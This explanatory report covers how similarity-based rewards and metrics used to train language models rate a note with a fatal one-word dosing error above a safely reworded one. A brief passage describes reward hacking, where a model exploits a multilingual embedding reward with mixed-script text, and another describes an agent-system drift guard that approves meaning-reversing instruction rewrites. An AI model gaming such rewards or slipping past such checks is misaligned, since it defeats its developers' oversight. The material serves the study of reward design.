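# Rare catastrophic errors in mostly correct AI outputs, and why similarity rewards miss them

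## What a similarity reward is and what makes a small error catastrophic

A similarity reward is a score used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The more closely a model's answer resembles one that people already trust, the higher the score. Developers use such scores for translation, summaries, advice and other tasks that have many acceptable answers. The method works tolerably well on average, but badly when one word determines whether an answer helps or harms the person who acts on it. Such words are common in medicine, software and chemistry.

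Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge instructions, the short notes that patients take home. For a patient with arthritis, a pharmacist has written this note of 40 words:

> Take methotrexate 10 mg once weekly for arthritis. Swallow the tablets whole with water while sitting or standing. Extra doses can be dangerous. Avoid alcohol, drink plenty of fluids, and seek medical advice immediately if you notice a sore throat.

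The advice is ordinary. The NHS's *What methotrexate is for* gives patients the weekly schedule, the water, the fluids and the warnings about alcohol and extra doses. Medsafe's *Spotlight on oral weekly methotrexate* (2025), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, lists a sore throat among the reasons to seek help at once. Now suppose the model produces answer A:

Consider an AI answer with one dangerous error: "Take methotrexate 10 mg once daily for arthritis. Swallow the tablets whole with water while sitting or standing. Extra doses can be dangerous. Avoid alcohol, drink plenty of fluids, and seek medical advice immediately if you notice a sore throat." Methotrexate for arthritis is taken once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal.

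On another attempt it produces answer B:

> For arthritis, take one 10 mg dose of methotrexate every week. Taking more than this can be dangerous. Sit or stand, and swallow the tablets whole with water. Avoid alcohol, stay hydrated, and get medical help immediately if you get a sore throat.

Answer A changes one word of the pharmacist's note, "weekly" to "daily", and Medsafe warns that mistaken daily use can be fatal. Answer B is reworded throughout but prescribes the same treatment as the note. Answer A shares 39 of the note's 40 words and answer B shares only 24, so a score that counts shared words rates the dangerous answer well above the safe one.

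### From words to a reward

The pharmacist's note is the reference, the trusted answer that a scoring program compares with the model's output. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while a 12-word German title breaks into 27 tokens. Counting the words in an English note is therefore nearly equivalent to counting its tokens.

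Shared words are one measure of resemblance. Another goes through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a word, a sentence or a whole text, and texts with related meanings should get vectors that lie close together. To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, programs usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_nv_n}{|u|\,|v|}$$

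Here $|u|$ and $|v|$ are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give a toy example that represents each word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. "Digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670), "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325) and "cherry" gets (442, 8, 2). The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. The embeddings in current systems have hundreds of dimensions or more, with values that a neural network learns from text, but the comparison works the same way.

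A reward is a number given to an answer, and it is higher for answers the developers want more of. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring program gives it a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-reward answers more likely. This repeats over many rounds. A similarity reward measures how closely an answer resembles a reference.

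Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a similarity reward to teach a small model Tibetan. The model wrote eight candidate texts for each prompt. A separate embedding model turned each candidate and the reference into vectors, and the reward was calculated from their cosine $s$. Candidates with a cosine at or below a threshold $\tau$, roughly what the model could reach before this stage of training, received no reward. Above the threshold, the reward was $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, which runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.9 would give a reward of 0.75. The reward was meant to give a paraphrase the same credit as a copy. In headline writing, the model's output had less word overlap with the reference than a conventionally trained model's, but automated judges preferred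 its headlines.

The scheme relies on the assumption that texts with nearly the same vector have nearly the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested their embedding model on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence, and it gave higher scores to pairs that were closer in meaning. That is a reasonable check for translation, but it doesn't show how far a vector moves when the only change is "weekly" to "daily".

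### Why anyone scores by resemblance

Some questions need none of this. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, teaching material on training with rewards, compares two tasks. The first is to add up all the primes below 20. A model earns a reward of 1 if it answers 77, which a line of code can check. The second is to explain opportunity cost. Someone has to judge the answer for clarity, accuracy and completeness, and there is no definitive version to check it against. A discharge note is like the second task. One can check parts of it exactly, especially the dose, but no short program can determine whether the whole note is good.

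An exact-match score is zero unless the response reproduces the reference answer verbatim, so a response that names the right drug inside a longer sentence gets no credit. For this reason, *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, a 2026 paper on medical question answering, relies mainly on token overlap instead. Answers A and B would both get zero by exact match, so the hospital couldn't use the score to choose which to hand out. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes quality in open-ended writing as a spectrum, and training needs a score that reflects those degrees of quality.

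People can supply such a score, but slowly. At eight candidates per prompt, a training set of 10,000 prompts yields 80,000 answers, and a pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need more than 1,300 hours. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that reward models require large numbers of these comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features that training then exploits. Reference answers are easier to obtain, because collections of good answers already exist and a strong language model can write more.

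*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple similarity score can match human preferences almost as often as a large reward model. The paper tested BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference, on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had recorded a preference. With five references per question, BLEU picked the answer users preferred 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters did so 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and choosing the longer answer did so 65.1% of the time. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute than a smaller reward model. It captured some factual correctness too. On a question about the world's population in 2000, a match on the figure 6.1 helped the better answer score higher.

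Training results are more mixed. Chang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with BLEU as its reward, and it averaged 44.6 on four tests of instruction following, against 45.9 with a reward model. In a similar comparison on other tests, Jiang and colleagues got 31.6 with BLEU and 37.3 with a reward model. They got 39.8 with their own reward, which looks for key words from the reference and checks style separately. The two studies used different training data and benchmarks, so their results don't show which account is right.

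The dispute matters less than it seems for answers A and B, because both groups measured the overall quality of answers. A reward can match human preferences in three out of four comparisons and still rank a note with a fatal error above a safe one if such pairs are rare in the data.

### Size and severity

The severity of an error is the harm it would do if someone acted on it. Severity is separate from how much text the error changes, and either can be large while the other is small.

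| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | "10 milligrams" in place of "10 mg" | "daily" in place of "weekly" (answer A) |
| Large edit | The whole note in other words (answer B) | A fluent note for some other patient's medicine |

A score that measured only the size of the edit would do well on two of these cells, because it would penalize the change of unit name only slightly and the note for the wrong medicine heavily. It would do badly on the other two, which contain answers A and B.

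*ParseBench-2* (2026), a test for programs that convert document pages into text, grades errors by their effect on a reader. It grades a flipped negation as critical, because it can mislead, and stray formatting code as benign. A wrong value in a form is critical, but a missing value with its caption intact is only a major error, because the reader can see the gap. By the same reasoning, a note that left out the schedule altogether would be safer than answer A, because the patient would have something to ask about. Severity grades are judgements, and *ParseBench-2* describes its own as its developers' expert opinion. They also depend on the reader, since a rheumatologist would question "once daily" where a new patient might not.

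In this report, a catastrophic error is an error of the highest severity in a small part of an otherwise correct output.

A critical span is a short stretch of text, such as a dose, a sign or a reagent name, whose change can turn a safe result into a harmful one. In the pharmacist's note, the drug, dose and schedule take up five of the 40 words. Spoken instructions to pilots are similarly built from a few fields, such as runway, heading and altitude. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) scored eight language models on their reading of such instructions, weighting each field by the consequences of getting it wrong. The score fell below 0.10 for 3,330 of 5,864 required actions, and in 61.1% of those cases the model had missed only one field. That figure is partly due to the scoring formula, which is designed to let one serious miss lower the whole score.

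The error harms anyone who follows the answer, and the correct remainder does nothing to prevent it. If anything, the remainder makes matters worse, because a note that is right about water, alcohol and sore throats seems to come from someone who knows the drug. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional analysis, bases its marking on "the dangerous wrong answer", one that sounds competent and leads to a bad outcome for anyone who acts on it. Nearly three quarters of its tasks have at least one compulsory criterion about avoiding a specific wrong answer. These wrong answers are often whole lines of reasoning, so they resemble the error in answer A in their consequence but not necessarily in their size.

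The error is also rare. If one note in ten had "daily" instead of "weekly", the hospital would find out on the first afternoon of testing. If only one in 1,000 had it, a trial of 200 notes would have an 82% chance of containing no such error, and the model would go into use without anyone having seen the problem. Rarity separates this problem from general incompetence. The models in the aviation test failed on more than half of the required actions, which is easy to notice.

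### What it is not

People often call any false statement by a language model a hallucination, particularly a fluent and invented one. Answer A could count as one. But the word describes only whether a statement is false, so it covers a wrong publication date as readily as a wrong dose. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) criticizes hallucination tests for counting such errors equally. He put 10,000 questions to 21 models and graded the errors from 0 to 4. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%, but clearly different distributions of severity. DeepSeek's errors became rarer much more slowly as severity increased. Wang's scale has limits here, because its highest grades go to confident invention. A made-up court ruling would score near 4, while a wrong dosing schedule for a real drug might score lower, as an error that misleads a typical reader, even though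 a patient could die of it.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a fault in the model's output raises its score. Zhang and colleagues foresaw a case of this. Their embedding model handled several languages, so a text that mixed Tibetan with Chinese could score high on similarity without being acceptable Tibetan. They added a second reward, 1 for text in a consistent script and 0 for a mixture. In answer A, the fault slightly lowers the score, because "daily" does not match the reference's "weekly". The problem is that the penalty is so small, and a model can make this mistake without having learned to exploit the reward.

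Similarity scores are good at catching answers that are wrong throughout, but answer A is not one of these. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) compared sound translations with unrelated ones and with versions whose words were shuffled. Every metric consistently gave the sound translation the better score. The paper calls these gross failures "catastrophic", which is nearly the reverse of how this report uses the word. The metrics had more trouble with small errors. No metric was reliable on every kind, and there were blind spots for wrong tenses, wrong titles and ancient words translated in their modern senses.

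The same study also found that nearly all the metrics tolerated acceptable variation, such as a different format for names, so harmless changes do not always lower similarity scores. However, reformatting a name is a much smaller change than the one in answer B, where 16 of the 40 words are new.

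## Word-overlap scores and the weight of one wrong word

The common overlap scores give credit word by word, which is enough to rank answer A above answer B. The hand calculation below treats each whole word as a token and ignores punctuation and capitalization. Programs differ on these points, so their scores may differ slightly.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1, the simplest of these scores, counts single words. It belongs to a family that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing machine summaries with human ones. Let $m$ be the number of words that the output $S$ shares with the reference $R$, where a repeated word counts only as often as both texts contain it. Precision is the shared part of the output, $m/|S|$, and recall is the shared part of the reference, $m/|R|$. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*,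 a study of models that correct clinical notes, combine the two in a harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2m}{|S|+|R|}$$

Answer A shares 39 of its 40 words with the note, so it scores 78/80, or 0.975. Answer B has 43 words and shares 27 of them with the note, not 24 as stated earlier, so it scores 54/83, or 0.65.

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For Answer A, $m$ is again 39. Answer B moves the warning about extra doses ahead of the advice on swallowing, and its $m$ is only 19.

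BLEU also counts short phrases. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, a 2002 paper on machine translation, define $p_n$ as the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of $p_1$ to $p_4$, multiplied by a penalty for brevity:

$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

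Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The word "daily" in answer A breaks the match for one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. The four precisions are therefore 39/40, 37/39, 35/38 and 33/37. Their product is 0.760, and its fourth root is 0.934. In a long text of $n$ words, changing one interior word lowers the score by about $2.5/n$, where 2.5 is the average of one, two, three and four. BLEU therefore penalizes a wrong word somewhat more than ROUGE-1, which subtracts $1/n$. It penalizes rewording much more than ROUGE-1 does, because rewording breaks up phrases throughout the text.

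| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A ("daily", dangerous) | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| Answer B (reworded, safe) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The penalty also shrinks as the amount of correct text grows. The same error in a 400-word leaflet would leave ROUGE-1 at 0.9975, although the patient would take the same overdose.

Extra references help only partly. If the hospital added a second note worded like answer B, that answer would match far more phrases and its BLEU score would rise. But answer A would keep its 0.93, because it would still match the first note nearly everywhere.

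### Matching by embedding

An obvious complaint about word counting is that "stay hydrated" earns nothing against "drink plenty of fluids". BERTScore addresses this by comparing embeddings of tokens. A language model gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it. Each token in the output is then paired with its closest counterpart in the reference, by cosine similarity, and the program averages the results. It does the same in the other direction. Write $u_i$ for the vectors of the output's tokens and $v_j$ for those of the reference's. The two averages, which Ahmed and colleagues treat as precision and recall, are then

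$$P=\frac{\sum_i \max_j \cos(u_i,v_j)}{|S|},\qquad Q=\frac{\sum_j \max_i \cos(u_i,v_j)}{|R|}$$

and BERTScore is $2PQ/(P+Q)$.

The program still averages over all the tokens. Suppose the 39 unchanged words of answer A match their counterparts perfectly and "daily" matches "weekly" with a cosine of 0.8. Both averages are then 39.8/40, or 0.995. If "daily" had a cosine of 0 with everything in the note, they would be 0.975, the same as ROUGE-1. In practice the change would also shift the vectors of neighboring words a little, so the averages would drop somewhat further, but a few small shifts among 40 tokens would still have very little effect.

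BERTScore is designed to give partial credit for related words, but it also gives credit for words with contrasting meanings, because they tend to occur in the same contexts and so have similar vectors. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) give the example "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza". Changing "best" to "worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, and changing "crusted" to "layer" gave 0.90. Embeddings of whole texts have a similar problem.

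### Weighting the words

A common alternative to counting every word equally is to give rarer words more weight, on the reasoning that "methotrexate" carries more information than "the". Recall is then the weight of the matched words divided by the weight of all words in the reference, so getting a reference word of weight $w$ wrong lowers recall by $w$ divided by that total.

Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 5 to each of the five words for drug, dose and schedule ("methotrexate 10 mg once weekly") and a weight of 1 to each of the other 35. Answer A's recall falls from 0.975 to 55/60, or 0.92. Answer B's recall falls from 0.675 to 39/60, or 0.65, because it says "every week" instead of "once weekly" and so misses two of the heavily weighted words. No other choice of weights would put answer B ahead on recall, because the only word answer A misses is "weekly", and answer B misses that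 word and 12 others.

Weighting could affect precision a little more, because "daily" appears in answer A but isn't in the reference, so it could be given a large weight. But it would have to weigh more than 23 ordinary words to lower answer A's precision to answer B's. Weighting words by rarity wouldn't achieve this, because "daily" is a common word.

Giving rare words more weight helps by increasing the penalty for a wrong drug name, but many of the words that reverse an instruction are short and common. Later versions of METEOR, a translation score that accepts synonyms and shared word stems, give function words less weight. Saadany and Orăsan tested METEOR on a translated tweet that was missing a "not", so it read "may God forgive you" instead of "may God not forgive you". The faulty version scored 0.91 and the correct one 0.99.

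### What planted errors show

These calculations start from a nearly perfect copy. To see how the scores behave on ordinary text, researchers have planted errors of known severity in translations and reports. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) contains 31,000 English examples from ten source languages, each pairing a decent machine translation with a copy containing one planted flaw. It uses 35 kinds of change, including a few extreme ones for comparison, and grades the errors as minor, major or critical. In one critical example, the year a consulate was founded changes from 1979 to 1997.

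The first result supports the scores. BERTScore rated the sound translation above the same translation with a critical error 98.1% of the time, and BLEU did so 80.3% of the time. BLEU's figure is lower at least partly because a planted error doesn't reduce the score where the translation already used a different word from the reference, and the test counts the resulting tie as a failure.

The second result concerns the size of the drop. Karpinska and colleagues divided the loss from each planted error by the loss from deleting the whole translation:

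$$z=\frac{\text{score}(\text{sound})-\text{score}(\text{flawed})}{\text{score}(\text{sound})-\text{score}(\text{empty})}$$

For BERTScore, a wrong number had a ratio of 0.044, roughly the share of one word in a sentence of 15 to 25 words. Putting the sentence in lower case, which the paper classes as a minor error, had a ratio of 0.33. Across the metrics that use neural networks, the ratios for a wrong number ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07. The ratios for shuffled words and unrelated translations ranged from 0.44 to 2.20, except for one metric that barely reacted to unrelated text.

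So BERTScore would nearly always choose correctly between two notes that differed only in "weekly" and "daily". But a model's two attempts at the same note usually differ in wording throughout, so a 0.044 drop in score is easily lost among larger drops with harmless causes. Some of the neural metrics in the 2022 test are now dated, but BLEU and BERTScore still average in the same way.

In a more direct comparison, Saadany and Orăsan made two versions of each of 100 restaurant reviews, changing one word each time. One change was harmless ("horrible to us" became "horrible to him"), and the other reversed the sentiment ("horrible to us" became "nice to us"). On BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, the average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100.

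Real mistranslations show a similar pattern. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan, 2024) collects about 800 dangerous errors that Google Translate made when translating Arabic tweets about mental health. In one, the translation added a "don't" to a statement of suicidal intent. BERTScore averaged 0.91 over the whole set, but this overstates the metric's failure because raw BERTScore values cluster near the top of the scale. After a standard rescaling, the average was 0.51. For most of the metrics, scores were highest for errors that changed the least text, such as a deleted word, a changed preposition or a misread negation.

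### Two clinical tests

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, separated two things one would want from a score: a low value for a dangerous error and a high value for a harmless change. They had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports, altering one aspect at a time, and experienced clinicians checked the results. A 3 cm mass that becomes 8 cm is a significant error, and "moderate-to-severe" in place of "severe" enlargement of the heart is an insignificant one. The 400 pairs gave these averages, out of 100:

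| Score | Significant errors (lower is better) | Insignificant changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |

All three scored the dangerous reports higher than the harmless ones. Reports with wrong sizes or distances, the errors here most like a wrong dose, scored 91.6 on BLEU and 99.1 on BERTScore. GREEN, a radiology score that relies on a language model, did better, but its averages for the two groups were about the same, 74.3 and 74.8.

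The design exaggerates the gap between the columns. In the pairs with significant errors, Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report, so that the error was the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they cut the context, sometimes down to the altered phrase, so that the metrics would not give high scores for the shared text. Rewording a phrase lowers the score far more when the phrase is scored alone than when it is part of a full report. The first column is better evidence because it shows how high a report still scores when it contains a significant error and little else has changed.

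A smaller test in the same paper sorts rewrites of four reports into five grades of severity. Every metric's average score was higher for the third grade, a single error that could affect treatment, than for the second, minor factual slips. Li and colleagues attribute this to the minor slips changing more of the text. Four reports are very few, but the result is what one would expect from how word-overlap scores are calculated.

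In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring speech recognition errors in 21 real calls with patients after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations in general practice. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with the machine transcripts. They graded each error 0 if it did not change their understanding of the patient's condition, 1 if the change had minimal clinical impact, and 2 if the impact was significant. They agreed on 79% of the grades and settled the rest by discussion.

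The team then checked 28 automatic scores against the grades, using 278 of the utterances. Transcripts with significant errors scored lower on average than those with harmless ones, by 0.10 on four-word BLEU, 0.19 on ROUGE-1 and 0.22 on BERTScore. For these three scores, rank correlation with the grades was −0.13, −0.22 and −0.23, where −1 would be ideal. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best, with a gap of 0.51 and a correlation of −0.42.

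Even the modest correlations probably make the overlap scores look better than they are. The transcripts had a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the reference) of about 50%. With that many errors, transcripts that lose more words also tend to lose more meaning. This pattern doesn't hold in an otherwise correct note, where one wrong word can change the meaning but barely lower the score.

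One pair of examples in the paper shows the scores disagreeing with the clinicians' grades. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing. The patient answered "Not throat" and went on to describe a feeling in the lips. The transcript had "not so", along with one stray "I", in an answer of 17 words. Both clinicians' final grade was 2, because the transcript had lost the denial of a life-threatening symptom. In another conversation, "been feeling fine" was transcribed as "it's sitting fine", and the grade was 0. All 28 scores rated the first transcript as better, including S-WER and HEVAL, which treat important words separately from the rest. On S-WER, where lower is better, the throat error scored 0.0094 and the harmless one scored 0.1111.

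### When a correct answer scores near zero

The opposite failure, a very low score for a correct answer, can be just as extreme. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, considered BLEU as a reward for open answers while training a model on medical questions. One reference was a 20-word sentence stating that the ratio of fetal to placental weight at term is typically about 6:1. BLEU gave the model's oddly written answer, "6:01", a score of 0.01, even though the researchers count it as concise and accurate.

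Better notation would hardly have raised the score, because for a one-word answer and a 20-word reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by $e^{1-20}$, or about six billionths. The penalty makes sense in translation, where a one-word rendering of a full sentence has left something out, but a question about a ratio needs only the ratio as its answer.

The team chose exact match and ROUGE-L instead, and averaged them in the main version of the reward. By the formula above, a bare "6:1" scores 2/21 on ROUGE-L against that sentence, or 0.095. The full sentence with a wrong ratio of 8:1 scores 0.95, ten times as much. The new reward may work well where the reference is also a short phrase, but in this example it still scores the wrong answer above the correct one.

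### Averages and single outputs

Papineni and colleagues anticipated such complaints in a footnote, where they write that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from it. Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". It loses credit unfairly, but other systems lose credit in similar ways on other sentences, so the effects cancel over many sentences. Their own test on about 500 sentences supported this, as BLEU ranked two human translators and three machine systems in the same order as human judges did.

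The defense holds when a developer wants to know which of two translation systems is better overall, because the unfair treatment of one paraphrase then matters little. But the unfairness cancels out only if both systems are equally exposed to it, and the cancellation doesn't make a rare error visible. Suppose two systems produce perfect copies of the reference notes, except that one writes "daily" for "weekly" once in 1,000 notes. Their average ROUGE-1 scores differ by 0.000025. Their BLEU scores differ by about 0.00007, far less than the standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.039 for 25-sentence blocks in the 2002 experiment. A third system that never made the mistake, but worded its notes like answer B, would come last by a wide margin.

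Medical benchmarks nevertheless use these scores for tasks where a single word matters. *MEDEC* (2024) tests whether models can find and correct an error in a clinical note, and grades the corrections with ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT (a model trained on human ratings). It cites the scores' high correlation with human judgments on clinical texts. *MedErrBench* (2026), a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic, reports the same three scores and BLEU.

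A word-overlap score can show high correlation across a varied set of texts and still fail on the one word at issue. In an example from MEDEC, the diagnosis is aortic stenosis in the faulty sentence and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in the correct one. The other 12 of the 14 words are the same. A system that returned the faulty sentence unchanged would score 12/14, or 0.86, on ROUGE-1. The better of two doctors who took the test averaged 0.73 for their corrections, according to the figures that Ahmed and colleagues reproduce.

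The other doctor averaged 0.39, lower than most of the nine language models, yet was more accurate than any of them at deciding whether a note contained an error. We can't tell from the score whether that doctor's corrections were wrong or just worded differently. Ahmed and colleagues concede that such metrics may penalize valid alternatives, and *MedGuards* (2026) proposes a measure that also accounts for medical facts and terminology.

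A similarity reward uses these scores to grade each answer separately, although Papineni and colleagues expected them to be unreliable for individual answers. Of answers A and B, the fatal one scores higher, by 0.32 on ROUGE-1 and about 0.7 on BLEU.

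## Embedding scores and changes of number, unit or negation

Whole-text embeddings, like those behind the Tibetan reward, could in principle correct both faults of the overlap scores by placing "stay hydrated" near "drink plenty of fluids" and "once daily" far from "once weekly". They usually place paraphrases close together, but they often fail to separate phrases like "once daily" and "once weekly", partly because of how the vector is built and partly because of what the embedding model learned in training.

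### From many tokens to one vector

An embedding model starts from token vectors, as BERTScore does. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) describes two common ways to get a single vector from these. One is to average them, and the other is to put a special marker in front of the text and use the marker's vector for the whole text.

Averaging dilutes each word. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens whose vectors all have length 1, and any two of them have cosine $c$. If one token gives way to another that has the same cosine $c$ with all the original tokens, the old and new averages have a cosine of

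$$1-\frac{1-c}{n\,(1+(n-1)c)}$$

For 40 tokens with nothing in common ($c=0$), this is 0.975, the same as answer A's ROUGE-1 score. If the tokens are fairly alike ($c=0.5$), it is 0.9994. Tokens in the same sentence tend to be alike because each vector also carries information about its context. Nastase and Merlo found them closer together in three later models than in BERT, an early one. But the calculation leaves out how the changed word shifts its neighbors' vectors, and a model could learn to make that shift very large when the word is "not".

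Whether an embedding model learns to separate texts that differ only in a number, unit or negation depends on its training, which for most embedding models is contrastive. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training raises the cosine within each pair and lowers the cosine between texts from different pairs. If the question is about methotrexate and the other passages are about tax law and football, the model can find the right passage by topic alone. Training then does not push it to separate two methotrexate notes with different schedules unless the training data includes such notes. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, suspect that contrastive training puts too little pressure on a model to arrange its vectors by quantity.

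*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) adapts a geometric argument from work on models that match images with text. If a sentence's vector has to stay close to the vectors of its main words, its best direction is roughly that of their sum. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same vector.

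### Opposites that score like synonyms

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, needed a way to score short phrases that language models had extracted from pathology and radiology reports. They tried three embedding models on sample pairs, including these:

| Pair | Small general model | Larger general model | Medical model |
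|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tumour" / "Evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "Liver metastases" / "Metastatic lesion in liver" | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The team chose the medical model because it handled abbreviations, spelling variants and other languages best. It also gives both pairs of opposites higher scores than both pairs of synonyms. If a hospital used this model with the reward formula from the Tibetan experiment and a threshold of 0.6, the output "Evidence of tumour" would receive 0.90 out of 1 when the reference was "No evidence of tumour". The output "Myocardial infarction" would receive 0.70 when the reference was "Heart attack".

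The same thing can happen in longer text. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, took a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations about grant funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The harmless edit added two words, while the one that reversed the meaning added one. This is one sentence tested with one embedding model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

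### Numbers and units

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. A model got a question right if the question's vector had a higher cosine similarity with the right answer's vector than with the wrong one's. The team repeated the test with 17 other number formats, such as decimals and percentages.

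Mean accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Models built from large language models averaged 0.56 and older types 0.51. Accuracy also depended on the number format, averaging 0.62 on numbers like 0.8 and 0.50 on four-digit whole numbers. The best result for any combination of model and format was 0.74. Further training on financial text did not improve the one model tested this way.

The test is harder than it looks because it depends on the cosine reflecting an inequality. A vector could record "20%" and "5%" perfectly without either being closer to "over 15%". The low accuracy is therefore good evidence that cosines can't compare quantities, but weaker evidence that a wrong number leaves the vector unchanged. To test that more directly, the team wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, with the numbers 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. The cosines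 were nearly all close to 1, higher than for the same numbers without the sentence. Neighboring numbers should be similar anyway, but the higher cosines with the sentence show that the rest of the text masks much of the difference. Most models also did better on the main test when the questions and answers were cut down to little more than the numbers.

Opitz and Michail removed the inequality. They gave 24 models short phrases such as "2 meters" and checked whether similarity fell as the physical distance grew: the cosine of "2 meters" with "2.5 meters" should be higher than its cosine with "7 meters". They did this for length, mass, volume and time over several ranges, and summarized the results with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If $C$ pairs are in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order,

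$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The best model had a tau of 0.50, so it ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly. The mean tau was 0.36, or about 68% of pairs. Newer and larger models weren't clearly better. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.40.

Some of the errors reflected how the numbers were written. In two widely used models, "2.5 liters" was closer to "7.5 liters" than to "3 liters". To test this, Opitz and Michail drew 100 random numbers and compared their embedding similarities with how close the numbers were in value and with how many single-character or single-token edits would turn one into the other. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity correlated more strongly with the edit measure than with closeness in value. In an extreme case, Google's embeddinggemma-300m, the correlation was 0.52 for character edits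 and 0.03 for value.

A score that tracks character edits rather than numerical differences is badly suited to doses. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character and multiplies the dose by ten, while changing it to "9.5 mg" takes three edits and alters the dose by a twentieth. Units have the opposite problem, because a correct conversion can look like an error. In the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, equal quantities in different units did not consistently reach a cosine near 1. The best pairing, seconds with milliseconds, reached about 0.9.

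Cosines don't need to track physical distance for every purpose. Opitz and Michail note that sensitivity to how a string looks helps with product codes and version numbers. A reward that only had to detect a changed dose wouldn't need a correct ordering either. But it would still need "10 mg" to be closer to "ten milligrams" than to "100 mg", and there is little assurance that these models place them that way.

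### A safety check that approved everything

Programs already use cosines to make pass-or-fail decisions. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited several of these gates. One was a drift guard in a working system of AI agents, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, and its cosine with the original was 0.9608.

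The zero is partly due to the cutoff. The lowest cosine for any of the 56 was 0.832, which was above the cutoff, so the guard could not have flagged any of them. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites in the test. But a stricter cutoff would hardly have helped. Frias measured balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad rewrites caught and the share of good ones approved), and no cutoff scored above 0.58, even when chosen on the test data.

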